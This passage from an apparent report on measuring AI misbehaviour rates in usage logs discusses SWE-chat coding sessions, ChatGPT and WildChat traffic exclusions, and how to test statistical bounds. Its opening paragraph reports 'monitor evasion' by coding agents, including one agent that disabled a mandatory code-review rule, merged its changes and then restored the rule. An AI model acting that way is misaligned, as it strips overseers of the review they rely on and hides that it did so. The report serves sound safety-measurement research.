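In the coding-agent measurement, the misconduct itself was similarly concentrated. The judge checked whole sessions for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work. In one example, an agent switched off the rule requiring a code review, merged its changes and then switched the rule back on. The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, but almost half of these cases came from one user. Without that user, the rate would be roughly 1%.

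A team with a tolerance of 1.5% would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether this user was in the log. The user is in the log, so its rate is 1.9%, which is above the tolerance. For a claim about coding agents in general, the number of severe cases greatly overstates how much evidence there is.

The user's projects had detailed rules for code review, which may explain why agents broke so many of them. Many other sessions had no review step, so agents couldn't evade a monitor in them. The rate over all sessions therefore understates how often agents evade a check when one exists. If half the sessions had no check, the rate among the others would be 3.8%. A team should decide before the review which rate it wants to bound, because bounding the rate among sessions with a check requires a list of those sessions.

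The group behind the measurement also warns against using its results to compare models. Developers used different models for different tasks, so a model with a high rate may have worked on projects with more rules to break. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* page likewise notes that exactly one system answered each prompt. Shuffling would give a valid bound on each model's rate in the log, but the difference between two rates could still come entirely from the tasks. A fair comparison would give each agent the same tasks.

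The Stanford page describes a different measurement on the same log. For each user prompt, a judge decides from the developer's next message whether the developer objected to what the agent did. This method would miss evasion that the developer never noticed, and it would count ordinary mistakes unrelated to monitoring.

*SWE-chat* also keeps growing, because its creators' software adds new sessions from public code repositories. It had about 6,000 sessions when they wrote their summary. A team that wants to bound a rate in it has to save a copy first and shuffle the sessions in that copy.

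The checks on the judge mostly address false positives. A second model generated arguments against each severe flag and could overturn it, but unflagged sessions did not get the same scrutiny. The group refined the judge's instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions and compared results with a small hand-labelled set. At a rate of about 2%, 100 random sessions would contain about two severe cases, too few to estimate how many the judge misses.

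### Traffic outside the sample

Williams and colleagues document their exclusions unusually well. They left out enterprise, API and temporary chats, conversations with attachments, traffic from the coding tool Codex, and all conversations from OpenAI employees and from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of each model. A separate experiment used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees, limited to those for which the team had the full state of the code.

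There are good reasons for these exclusions, mostly privacy and technical constraints, but they limit what we can conclude from the rates. Someone who plans to misuse ChatGPT may well choose a temporary chat, for example. Williams and colleagues list the excluded kinds of traffic but don't say how much there was of each, so a reader can't calculate a worst-case bound for ChatGPT as a whole. Such a bound would be very wide anyway. If 1% of traffic is missing and every missing turn is harmful, that adds up to 1,000 harmful turns per 100,000 to the measured rate, three times the rate of the most common misbehaviour they measured.

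Public logs may be filtered before release. The public version of WildChat omits conversations that moderation software flagged, and researchers need permission to use the full version. Kireyev used the full version because the flagged conversations were the most useful for studying refusals. A team that estimated a harm rate from the public version would mostly be measuring harm that the software had missed or classified as harmless. Reviewing that version in random order could give a valid bound on its own harm rate, but not on the rate in the full version.

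Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a substitute for private logs. They had three newer models answer 100,000 of its conversations and used the results to forecast misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat conversations took place in 2023 and 2024 on a free service that published them, so they differ from current ChatGPT traffic in several ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate which of these differences caused the larger error.

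Pinterest measures something closer to delivered harm. Its population includes every post viewed at least once that day, whether or not anyone reported it, and excludes posts that moderators removed before anyone saw them. Dobi and colleagues found that this measure was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so a team that relies on reports could easily miss a change in what users see. They keep the rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the result.

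Very rare harms can be absent from a sample even when nothing is excluded. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from situations where such failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as Pinterest does with its risk scores.

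### Testing running bounds on logs that already have labels

None of these measurements tests how often a running bound would have given a false all-clear on its log. Researchers could test this without collecting new data, because Kireyev has released refusal labels for about 354,000 conversations, and WildChat's records include each conversation's time and the user's hashed IP address. If researchers treat the labels as correct, they can calculate the exact overall rate and check whether any given all-clear is wrong.

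The researcher could set a tolerance just below the log's actual harm rate and run thousands of simulated reviews. In shuffled order, at most 5% of the reviews should wrongly end in an all-clear, so a consistently higher share would mean the software has a mistake. Shuffling the users but reading each user's conversations together would show how much real clustering raises the error rate. Time order allows only one review from the beginning of the log, but the researcher could start reviews at many different dates and compare each result with the harm rate from that date onward.

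This would measure the errors for refusals, and the errors for harm could be larger or smaller. The ChatGPT labels would be better for measuring the errors for harm, but OpenAI removed the account identifiers before the analysis, so the team could test time order but not clustering by user. Kireyev couldn't run either test on the other public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, because it has neither user identifiers nor timestamps.
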